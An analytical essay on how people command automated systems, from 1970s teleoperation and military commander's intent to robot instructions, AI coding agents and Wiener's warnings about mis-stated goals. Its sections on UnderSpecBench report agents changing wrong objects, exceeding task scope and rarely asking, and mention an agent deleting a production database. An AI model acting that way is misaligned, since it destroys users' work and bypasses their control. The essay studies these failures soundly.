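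The operator can rule out most of the combinations with one sentence. Suppose she says, "Take block A to X and leave the gripper at Y," on a table with 8 × 8 positions. Without this hint, the computer has to consider 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 combinations. With it, the computer can treat everything except A as an obstacle, since only A will move, and plan three short trips for the gripper: to A, from there to X, and on to Y. Each trip needs a map of 64 positions, or 192 in all, about a fortieth of the original number.

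The operator can also give vaguer hints. In a harder version of the doorway problem, on a table with 6 × 6 positions, two objects block a third. The operator names the objects that might have to move and a few places where they could go. The computer decides which ones to move, in what order and to which places. Whitney estimated that a PDP-8, a small computer of the time, would need 147 seconds to do this, compared with about 4,800 days to search the full set of states.

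Today's computers could search that full set of about 3.4 million states in seconds. But faster computers only postpone the problem, because ten objects on the same small table would produce more than 10¹⁷ states. People see at a glance that an object in a doorway has to move first, and Whitney thought it wasteful to make the computer work this out while the operator had nothing to do.

He demonstrated the simpler parts of his method with a plotting table he had converted into a manipulator. It grasped and moved square objects in an area 15 inches wide, and the computer took about a second to plan a movement. He worked out the searches with several movable objects only on paper.

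Whitney also saw limits that a faster search wouldn't remove. If the gripper drops an object between two grid positions, or gets caught among some pipes, no state describes the situation and no command corrects it, even if the operator can see exactly what to do. He therefore wanted to give her a joystick as well. He doubted that she would always want the most powerful command, because a long plan commits her to events she can't foresee. He guessed that operators would accept at most about ten pick-and-place operations per command and would mostly use commands of medium power, but he didn't test this.

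### Commands that the operator builds

Perceptronics, a California company working for the US Navy, let operators build commands as powerful as they wanted. Chu, Crooks and Freedy (1980), in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*, report four years of work on the company's task-oriented supervisory command language, TOSC. The operator controlled a hydraulic arm with two joysticks and a special keyboard. She pressed keys in the order of a short sentence: an action, a thing, a number, and "do". "Go to point 8, do" sent the arm to a position she had stored earlier by steering it there. She could also store paths and chain any of these commands together.

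One chain for closing a valve began with a stored path that took the arm to the valve. The computer then handed control back to the operator, who lined up the gripper by joystick and pressed "continue". The arm moved forward, grasped the handle, turned it by running another stored chain twice, let go, backed off and returned along the same path. The operator could still nudge the arm with the joystick while a chain was running.

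Chu and colleagues adapted this structure from a program by the computer scientist Earl Sacerdoti that advised human apprentices. The program broke a job into smaller and smaller steps until the apprentice knew how to do each one. With TOSC, the person breaks down the job until the computer can carry out each step.

In the third year, the team tested whether chains saved time. Paid participants did a simulated maintenance job on a structure of pipes, which included turning valves and placing rings and caps. They watched the arm on television, with either a clear or a degraded picture. In one condition they could use only the joysticks and fixed commands, such as "grasp" and "forward". In the other they could also define chains. Each figure in the table is the time with chains divided by the time with fixed commands, so a value below 1 means chains were faster.

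| Task and picture | Carrying out the task | Including time to define the chains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, clear | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Whole job, degraded | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Turning valves, clear | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Turning valves, degraded | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Placing rings and caps, clear | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| Placing rings and caps, degraded | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Chains cut the time for carrying out the whole job by more than half. With a clear picture, the saving was 51 percent according to the report's text and 56 percent according to its table of ratios, but defining the chains took up all the time saved. Valve turning gained the most because it consists of a few separate steps that repeat. Placing rings and caps requires smooth movements of several joints, which took longer to record.

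Defining a chain takes time once, but the chain saves time on every use. With a clear picture, defining the chains for the whole job took 1.02 − 0.44 = 0.58 times as long as one run with fixed commands. If the same chains worked unchanged on later runs, n runs would take 0.58 + 0.44n instead of n. Two runs would take 1.46 instead of 2, a saving of 27 percent. For a job done only once, the operator may as well use fixed commands, unless the picture is poor. The degraded picture made the job take 17 percent longer with fixed commands but had much less effect with chains.

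The experiments had only 6 to 12 participants each, and Chu and colleagues regarded them as a guide for designing the language rather than a strict test of the whole system's effectiveness. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that storing a procedure is worth the effort when it has distinct steps and will be needed again.

### A shared library of plays

A TOSC chain runs the same commands each time, except where the operator steps in. When people delegate to each other, they can leave more details unspecified. When a captain calls a play in football, the players know its purpose and general plan, and they adapt the details to what the other team does.

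*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes a design called Playbook, which lets a supervisor use a different form of command for each part of a job. The supervisor and the machine share a library of named plans, or plays, each of which divides into smaller tasks. With uncrewed aircraft, the supervisor might call a play for watching an area and let the software choose the aircraft and routes. She might also pick the aircraft herself, rule out a route, or specify one part of the plan in detail. The machine completes whatever she leaves open, within the limits she has set.

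Their article describes a prototype and a usage scenario. The main experimental evidence comes from an earlier study, *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* by Parasuraman and colleagues (2005). Participants supervised a team of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using automated plays, waypoints for individual robots, or both. When they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, they won more often and finished sooner if plays were available. In a second experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. In a third, flexible interfaces had an advantage with four robots but not with eight.

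The plays in this game were simple, so the study offers little evidence of how well people would manage a large library of them. The results suggest that a named plan is more useful when the supervisor can still give detailed orders, at least while she has time to consider them.

### Why plainer language can mean more work

A supervisor who could give commands in ordinary speech wouldn't have to learn a keyboard or a list of plays. Early designers moved in this direction. In *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, Hill and Bliss describe ARM, a language that let novice programmers write readable programs of motions.

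McCandlish quoted a warning about this from a 1963 talk by the Soviet computer scientist A. P. Yershov, who called the situation paradoxical. Yershov argued that the richer a command language is and the closer it comes to human speech, "the greater the labor" of fitting one's own words to what the formal system can accept. An operator whose keyboard has a "grasp" key can see that she can ask for that action. If a system accepts only some English sentences, she has to guess which ones. It may accept "pick up the rock" but not "get me that rock", and she can't predict this from her knowledge of English.

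A 1973 experiment by Ferrell supports this. Chu and colleagues summarize it as showing that people performed manipulation tasks better with a restricted artificial language than with a free format resembling English. They explain that people can easily state the goal of a whole task in English but find it hard to describe complicated arrangements of objects and movements. For example, it's much easier to say "Put the rock in the box" than to describe how the hand should tilt to get the rock past the lid.

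In the keynote in the Parker and Weisbin proceedings, Sheridan explained that free-form speech works so well between people because they assume a great deal about each other, for example that what they say is relevant and consistent and that both want to cooperate. They also share a culture and usually know what the job is. If a supervisor asks for another rock and a colleague at the control desk replies, "The box is full," the supervisor takes it as a reason to stop or to find another box. These shared constraints rule out most of the things the sentence could mean. Sheridan concluded that more constraints make communication richer and freer, and that a computer without them couldn't work out what a message was meant to achieve.

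His point is compatible with Yershov's. A system that accepts English words but lacks the assumptions people share gives the speaker freedom she can't use. She has to spell out everything that another person would have taken for granted, in phrases the system happens to recognize.

Language models have removed most of this work. They accept many wordings of the same request, and they have learned from human writing many of the assumptions Sheridan had in mind. They can also translate a request into a formal language that the person doesn't know, as Claude did when it wrote commands for Perseverance. In Whitney's terms, a machine understands a command if it can translate it into its own steps.

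But he added that a better language can't make up for elementary commands that the machine lacks. An arm that can't sense weight can't pick out the heaviest rock and put it in the box, however well a model translates the request. The person also has to check the translation if a mistake would be serious, as JPL's engineers did with the Mars drives. A language model can't supply facts that only the speaker knows, such as which of two similar rocks she had in mind.

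### Measuring a set of commands

Designers can compare command sets by measuring how reliably the machine receives the intended command. They have people issue each command many times and count which commands the machine receives. The counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each intended command and a column for each command received. The matrix below is for Whitney's four simplest commands, with 10 percent of each received incorrectly and these errors split evenly among the other three.

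| Intended | Received "open" | Received "close" | Received "left" | Received "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.900 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Close | 0.033 | 0.900 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Left | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Right | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.900 |

Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If the supervisor uses all four commands equally often, each carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits when there are no mistakes. (Whitney's code used exactly two bits for each, so a plan of five steps took ten bits to send.) Mistakes reduce this by the uncertainty that remains about the intended command once the machine has received one:

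−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1/3) ≈ 0.63 bits

So each command carries about 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits. The measure can show when a larger vocabulary isn't worth having. Eight equally likely commands could carry 3 bits each without errors, but if each is mistaken 30 percent of the time, equally often for each of the other seven, it carries only about 1.28 bits, less than a command from the set of four.

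The calculation uses only the frequencies in the matrix, so it doesn't account for what the commands do. Mistaking "left" for "right" counts the same as mistaking "left" for "open", even if there is a cliff on the right. Four commands that each move the hand one centimeter score as high as four that each complete an hour's work.

The measure can even give a perfect score to a system that gets every command wrong. Suppose a wiring fault swaps open with close and left with right, so that the gripper opens and drops the rock when the supervisor orders it to close. Anyone who knows about the fault can tell from the gripper's movement exactly which command she gave, so each command still carries the full 2 bits.

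## What a command leaves unsaid, and when the machine should ask

A machine can receive every word of a command correctly and still lack the information to carry it out. If two rocks lie beside the box on the Moon, "pick up the rock beside the box" could refer to either. Such a command is underspecified because it leaves open which action, object or scope the supervisor intends.

People constantly give each other underspecified commands, which usually work because they share so much context. For example, people don't mention a rock's color when asking for it if it's the only one within reach.

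When a listener guesses wrong, a quick "sorry, which one?" usually fixes the misunderstanding. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which people made such repairs about once every 1.4 minutes, in similar ways across widely separated languages. But people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. A supervisor may therefore leave out as much as she would with a colleague but catch fewer misunderstandings.

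### Officers who had to work out their commander's intent

Armies have long faced this problem, because battles rarely go to plan and the commander may be out of reach when they don't. A US Army order therefore includes a statement of the commander's intent, which should let subordinates adapt the plan by themselves. *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) treats this arrangement as supervisory control with people in the machine's place, and measures how well it works.

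Four battalion commanders each wrote an order, with a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The company commanders wrote their own orders and briefed them back. An investigator then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company couldn't complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, a company succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described how they expected each company to respond. Without hearing those descriptions, the company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commanders then watched the videos and judged whether the decisions matched their intent.

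Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and made the right decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 percent.

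The figure applies only to events outside the plan, and it comes from a small group. It is still low for people who shared a profession and its vocabulary, and who had a written statement with enough information to decide. Successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and referred to the statement of intent, which unsuccessful officers generally didn't mention. Some of the unsuccessful officers kept to their assigned mission even when a nearby event endangered the larger goal, and a few refused to act without more information.

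It may help if the leader also explains what matters most. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people rank possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task, and measured their agreement about the leader's intent by the correlation between their rankings. Agreement was higher when the leader's values were explicit. An officer who knows the commander would rather lose time than a bridge can apply this to situations the order doesn't cover.

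### What people leave out as a task grows

Robots now accept ordinary sentences too, so researchers can measure what those sentences omit. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 college students with no robot experience videos of a simulated robot arm doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by color. For each video, the students typed what they would naturally say to get another person to do the same thing, producing 750 instructions.

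Xu and Wu divided each task into events, where an event is one action on one object with one destination. A task with K events therefore has 3K components. They gave a component 0 if the instruction omitted it, 1 if the instruction mentioned it but the listener had to look at the scene to identify it, and 2 if the instruction named it directly. They then calculated three measures:

coverage = (components scored 1 or 2) / 3K

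groundedness = (components scored 2) / 3K

decomposition = (events expressed separately) / K

A table holds a banana, an apple, a lemon and one bowl. The instruction "Put all the fruit in the bowl" describes three events, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine components. The instruction names the action and the destination directly, so those six components score 2 each. "All the fruit" covers the three objects, but the listener has to look at the table to identify them, so each scores 1. Coverage is 9/9 = 1, groundedness is 6/9 ≈ 0.67, and decomposition is 1/3 ≈ 0.33 because one expression stands for three events. "Put the fruit away" would omit the destination and reduce coverage to 6/9.

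The next table shows the averages for the students' instructions.

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Instructions for long tasks were less than twice as long as those for single events. The students still mentioned about three quarters of the components, but they left the listener to identify the objects and divide the job into steps. When the events had nothing in common, 63 percent of the instructions listed them one by one, compared with only 12 percent when a rule such as "all the black objects" covered them.

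The study's wording may have exaggerated the effect. The students were first asked what the robot's user had wanted to accomplish, which encourages people to write about goals. Xu and Wu also had the students address a person, because people who address a robot may adapt to what they think it can understand.

People who program a robot step by step tend to make the opposite mistake of specifying too much. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe a nurse who tells a hospital robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway, it still goes to the empty room first because that step comes before the handover, even though the nurse cared only about the delivery. Their system asks users to write out the steps, removes those that later steps already imply, and then asks whether the user cares about each remaining action or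 only about its result. A longer command is therefore not always better, since it may include details the supervisor would gladly have left to the machine.

### What the robots could and couldn't fill in

Xu and Wu then tested how much of the missing information robots could recover. They used three models that turn camera pictures and an instruction directly into arm movements, and ran them on 120 simulated tasks, ten times for each kind of instruction. For each task, a language model wrote instructions that left out different information. The table gives the results for π0.5, the most successful of the three models, with example wordings for a banana and a bowl.

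| What the instruction provides | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, named directly | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| Objects the robot must identify by looking | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| The result, but not the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| The action, but not the object or destination | "Put it away" | 26.9% |
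| The purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The robot's performance dropped only slightly when the instruction and the picture together made clear what to do. For example, if the banana should be in the bowl, the robot has to put it there. Performance dropped far more when the robot had to work out the purpose, because many different movements can clear a table.

Tasks with several events were harder even when the instruction listed every event. π0.5 succeeded in 23.5 percent of them with such instructions, 15.9 percent when the instruction grouped the events ("put the banana and the apple in the bowl") and 13.1 percent when it described them as a set ("put all the fruit in the bowl"). Across the three models, each event that the instruction didn't express separately lowered the success rate by 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points, while each component that the robot only had to identify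 by looking lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6. People shorten instructions most by not dividing up the task, which is one of the things these robots were worst at doing for themselves.

Incomplete instructions explain only some of the failures, however. π0.5 still failed 62 percent of the time with complete instructions, and replacing them with a bare purpose lowered the success rate by 15 points. Some of the remaining failures came from how the commands were delivered. π0-FAST, the weakest model, completed 8.2 percent of the multi-event tasks when it received all the steps at once and 19.5 percent when it received them one at a time. When the arm also returned to its starting position between steps, π0.5 gained another 11.8 points, probably because it had mostly learned to begin movements from there.

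A planning program could split a person's request into steps and pass them on one at a time. But it would need to receive a signal when each step was finished, which the simulator supplied in this experiment. A robot in a real kitchen would have to detect this itself. The results also provide little evidence about requests with more than one reasonable interpretation, because every task had one correct outcome and the robots had no way to ask for clarification.

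### Coding agents that guess

AI agents can ask questions, and they are much better with language than these robots, but they often act without enough information. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of tasks in building, releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches (parallel versions of the code), undoing a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behavior of a real tool.

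Each of the 69 requests had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about the object (from a full name to something like "the old one"), and two levels of stakes (a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across the versions of a task, so only the wording could explain a difference in behavior. The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems and didn't need approval for their actions. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the right object, changed a wrong one, or done more than the task required.

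Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. In the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or exceeded the scope 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the combination. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the detailed results show that those shares are lower, at 27.0 to 46.3 percent, because the agents often didn't act.

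The precision of the object mattered most, as the pooled results show.

| | Object fully named | Vaguest reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted, share of all runs | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Did the right thing and nothing more, share of runs with action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong object, share of runs with action | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the scope, share of runs with action | 31.4% | 87.0% |

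The agents acted only slightly less often, although their actions were now almost always wrong. They typically picked a plausible object from those they found in the system and acted on it.

This is compatible with Xu and Wu's finding that robots cope well when they have to identify an object by looking, because in that case the machine can get the missing information from the world. "The yellow fruit" fits one object on the table, and a careful look is enough to find it. "The old branch" may fit several branches, and looking won't reveal which one the developer meant, because only the developer knows.

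Higher stakes hardly changed the agents' behavior. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent on shared ones, and the share of refusals rose from 0.5 to 1.0 percent. There were only two levels of stakes, and they differed only in the wording of the request, so a stronger warning might have had more effect. A careful person would still hesitate more before changing a system that others depend on. The agents also exceeded the scope far more often in some kinds of work than in others: in 14.4 percent of runs on issue lists and project boards, but in 59.8 percent of runs on deployment and traffic control, where one setting can affect many services. (In 2026 an agent working on a test system deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS.)

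Whether an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by providing a specific tool for it. They didn't test this by adding or removing the tool, and the harnesses may differ in other ways.

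Codex-5.1-mini asked more often in the Codex harness than in OpenCode, but it overstepped about equally often, in 32.6 percent of all runs in Codex and 32.2 percent in OpenCode. Correct actions fell from 25.3 percent of runs in OpenCode to 15.5 percent in Codex. So the agent wasn't asking in the cases where it would otherwise have done damage. An answer might have let it finish some of the tasks it asked about correctly, but the benchmark counted a question as not acting and didn't continue from there.

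Most of the models in the study were small and inexpensive, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest agents. But any agent that can both act and ask needs a way to decide which to do.

### What a question is worth

Sheridan used a formula from decision theory to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone who has to act. Let x stand for the things the supervisor might mean, p(x) for the probability of each, and V(u, x) for the value of taking action u when she means x. If the machine can find out x for certain before it acts, the value of doing so is

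Σ p(x) max V(u, x) − max Σ p(x) V(u, x)

Both maximums are over the possible actions u. In the first term, the machine learns what she means and then takes the best action for that meaning. In the second, it must choose one action for all the things she might mean. The difference is the value a perfect answer would add.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete the old branch, and two branches fit the description. Deleting the right one is worth 10, because it tidies up the project. Deleting the wrong one is worth −100, because someone loses work. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent is 95 percent sure which branch she means, acting at once is worth

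0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

on average. With a perfect answer it would always delete the right branch and get 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If the agent is only 80 percent sure, acting at once is worth 8 − 20 = −12. Doing nothing is better than that, so the answer is worth 10 − 0 = 10.

| How sure the agent is | Value of acting at once | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
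|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.9 | Act | 1.1 |
| 95% | 4.5 | Act | 5.5 |
| 85% | −6.5 | Do nothing | 10 |
| 80% | −12 | Do nothing | 10 |

The agent should ask if the answer would help more than interrupting the developer would hurt. If the harm of an interruption is 2, the agent should ask at 95 percent confidence but not at 99 percent. The harm includes her lost concentration and the delay to the job, so the same question may be worth asking at noon but not at midnight.

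The stakes matter as much as the probability. If a deleted branch is easy to restore and a mistake is worth only −1, acting when 80 percent sure is worth 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, and an answer adds just 2.2. According to the formula, an agent should become more careful as the possible damage grows, even if it's no less sure what the supervisor means, but the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly did.

The formula also shows why a single confidence threshold isn't enough. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol by which agents contact people through services such as Slack or email. In its example, an agent repairing an online service finds two configuration files that might be the active one. Its confidence in each is below 0.8, so it sends an engineer a message with two buttons, one for each file. A threshold of 0.8 would be too low for the values in the branch example, because an agent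 that was 85 percent sure would go ahead and lose 6.5 on average. If a mistake were worth only −1, the same threshold might produce needless questions.

The protocol partly makes up for this with a second rule: the agent needs permission for any irreversible action, however confident it is. The agent in the example therefore needs approval before it restarts the service. This rule is a crude version of the formula, with two levels of stakes instead of a continuous scale, but nobody has to assign a numerical value to a lost branch. Liang and colleagues demonstrate the protocol in one simulated case and report no measurements of how often it prevents errors or how many messages people receive.

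### An agent that is too sure of itself

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the machine is to be right. Suppose the agent estimates a 95 percent chance that it has picked the branch the developer means, but such estimates prove right only 80 percent of the time. It calculates that acting will gain 4.5 on average, when acting actually loses 12. It also values the question at 5.5 instead of 10.

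This error doesn't always matter. If the penalty for interrupting is 2, the agent will still ask, because its mistaken estimate is higher than that. If the penalty is 7, the agent will go ahead when it should have asked. Lowering the penalty therefore protects against overconfidence as well as ignorance, which is a reason to do it even for a capable agent. However, an agent that's absolutely certain will never ask, however small the penalty.

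Ji and colleagues didn't ask their agents how confident they were, so their study doesn't measure this error directly. But with the vaguest references, the agents acted in 59.5 percent of runs and did the right thing in only 8.6 percent of those. They either misjudged their chances of being right or didn't let those chances affect what they did, and it's hard to tell which from the outside. If they misjudged their chances, better estimates would help. If they ignored them, they would have to give more weight to the damage they could do.

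An agent must also recognize that there's something to ask about. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked questions steadily more often as the object was described less precisely, but not as the intended action was. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked a question in 30.2 percent of runs when the action was stated most clearly. That rose to 63.1 percent at the third level, then fell to 49.6 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that finds several branches can easily ask which one the user means. A vague purpose doesn't come with a list of options. In that case, it might help if the agent described what it was about to do and let the supervisor correct it.

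### Confirmation that confirms nothing

Instead of asking an open question, a machine can show the supervisor how it has interpreted a command and wait for approval. This is the simplest form of feedback on a command, and it requires less of the machine, which doesn't have to detect its own uncertainty. But the supervisor has to notice any misinterpretation.

On December 20, 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 failed to notice in time that their Boeing 757 was turning toward the wrong radio beacon. They were approaching Cali, Colombia, at night and had accepted a late change of runway that left them little time to prepare. According to the Colombian civil aviation authority's accident report, they wanted to fly directly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. One of the pilots entered "R" in the flight management computer. The computer had stored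 Rozo under its full name, and for "R" it offered Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The pilot selected Romeo and confirmed the change, and the autopilot began turning left, toward the mountains.

By the time the crew realized they were off course and turned back, high ground lay between them and the valley, and the airplane was still descending. It hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

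The computer had required a confirmation and then carried out the command it received. The airline's procedures also required the pilot to get the other pilot's agreement before making such a change, but the pilot didn't. The investigators blamed the crew's planning and their decision to continue the approach, among other things. The chart and the computer's database covered the same beacons, but the letter R meant something different in each, and the investigators named the difference between the chart and the database as a contributing factor.

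A confirmation is useful only if it makes a wrong interpretation look different from the right one. An entry labeled "R" looks correct to a hurried pilot who expects Rozo. A message such as "this beacon is 130 miles away and behind the mountains" would have been harder to overlook. In the branch example, "Delete old-login?" only repeats a name that the developer may have confused with another, so an agent could show who last worked on the branch and when.

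Frequent confirmations also lose their effect. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure doesn't show that people are careless. But someone who has approved the last dozen requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next. Even someone who reads each request carefully can confirm only that the machine has understood her, not that she asked for the right thing.

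### When the person gives the wrong answer

In the examples so far, the supervisor has always answered correctly. On January 12, 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, asked a good question at the right time but got the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

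A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't explained the assistant's answer.

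Waymo had already reported a different fault, in the cars' own software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025, two months before the assistant's mistake.

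In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry will look for the causes, so we don't yet know how many violations involved a remote assistant. A software update that makes the car stop correctly can't prevent a violation if a person then tells it to go.

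The formula can be extended to answers that are sometimes wrong. Return to the agent that is 95 percent sure which of two branches to delete, and suppose that the developer's answers are right 90 percent of the time, perhaps because she reads messages in a hurry. If the agent simply obeys, it deletes the right branch 90 percent of the time, and the result is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

That is worse than the 4.5 the agent would have gained by acting without asking, because it has replaced its own judgment with a less reliable one.

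It does better if it combines the two. When the developer names the branch that the agent already had in mind, which happens 86 percent of the time, the agent is almost certainly right and deletes it. When she names the other one, the agent can't be sure of either, so it leaves both alone or asks again. Even if it never asks again, the result is worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−100) = 8.05

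The same imperfect answer now adds 3.55 instead of subtracting 5.5. These figures assume that the developer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both find the same branch name confusing, their agreement is weaker evidence.

Waiting usually delays a car in front of a school bus by a minute or so, while a mistake could kill a child. The car should therefore give less weight to a "no" from the assistant if its own cameras show flashing lights. It could stay where it is and ask a second person, or ask the first one to look again at a close-up of the stop arm. A "yes" doesn't need the same scrutiny, because if it's wrong, the car has only waited unnecessarily.

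## When the stated goal is not the one that was wanted

A developer tells an agent to delete every branch that nobody has changed for a year, and the agent does so. One of those branches held the only copy of a release that a customer still uses. Her command specified the action, the objects and the scope. If the agent had asked whether she meant every branch unchanged for a year, she would have said yes. Her stated goal was wrong because she wanted to delete useless branches, and a year without changes was a poor sign that a branch was useless.

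### Wiener's argument

The classic account of this failure is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. He began by rejecting the belief that people can always control a machine because they built it. A checkers program of the time learned from its own games, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. He might work out how it had won, but only after the game was over. Wiener argued that human criticism of a fast machine may likewise have no effect until long after it is needed.

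To prevent a disaster, a person needs both a way to change the machine's course and data that show when to change it. Wiener compared a supervisor without such data to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he doesn't sense the position of his body.

He concludes from these two steps that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, the owner had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one the owner really desires and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

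Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to practice on a war game with rules for victory, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

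The argument has three premises: the machine's stated purpose differs from the real one, the machine pursues the stated purpose effectively, and nobody can prevent or undo the damage in time. The last premise can hold for different reasons. The apprentice sees the water rising, but he has forgotten the spell that stops the broom. The factory owner doesn't know that he should stop production, though he could do so whenever he liked. Even a slow factory can do the damage if it runs long enough before he looks at the sales figures.

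Frequent correction therefore makes the argument much weaker. Suppose the factory makes 2,000 bottles a day more than it can sell. After 180 days the owner has 360,000 surplus bottles, but if he checks sales every week, he can correct the order when he has 14,000. The order is equally wrong in both cases, but with weekly checks it only has to be good enough for a week. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observed that people usually reach their goals this way, by comparing intermediate results with what they expected, so that "the feedback goes through us". He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking control.

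A supervisor can't always correct a mistaken goal in time, because some actions, such as starting a war, can't be undone. The supervisor also has to notice that the result is wrong. If the factory reports only the number of bottles made, its reports will look good even when the result is not what the supervisor wanted. Wiener noted a similar weakness in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail in a harmless way. They protect people only from dangers that someone has already recognized.

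### Why people can't simply write down what they want

If the purpose has to be right in advance, an engineer would try to state it more carefully as an objective function, a formula that assigns a value to every possible result. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, thought such a formula was seldom if ever available, and that with real people and real processes "to talk of optimal control is mostly nonsense".

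People can tell better from worse in situations they have thought about, but they struggle to judge a long series of unfamiliar ones. Some formal methods ask them to choose between lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer a 70 percent chance of one result and a 30 percent chance of another, while the second offers an even chance of two other results. Sheridan considered many of these methods disastrous in practice, although they were rigorous in theory.

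Part of the difficulty is that people's objectives conflict. Suppose the lunar arm has four possible plans for getting a rock into the box.

| Plan | Time | Risk of dropping the rock |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight across | 10 minutes | 8% |
| B: slower, with a firmer grip | 15 minutes | 3% |
| C: around the camera | 20 minutes | 5% |
| D: in small steps with checks | 40 minutes | 1% |

The computer can reject plan C however the supervisor weighs time against risk, because B is both faster and safer. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Choosing among them requires a judgment about how much time a given reduction in risk is worth. In his 1988 keynote in Parker and Weisbin, Sheridan suggested that such trade-offs may be the ultimate reason to keep human operators, even if engineers could automate everything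 else.

Suppose the supervisor tries to express her judgment as a formula, in which each percentage point of risk counts as much as w minutes:

cost = minutes + w × risk in percentage points

Plan A has the lowest cost if w is below 1, B if w is between 1 and 12.5, and D if w is higher. She may have no idea what her w is, and it may change if the rock turns out to be rare.

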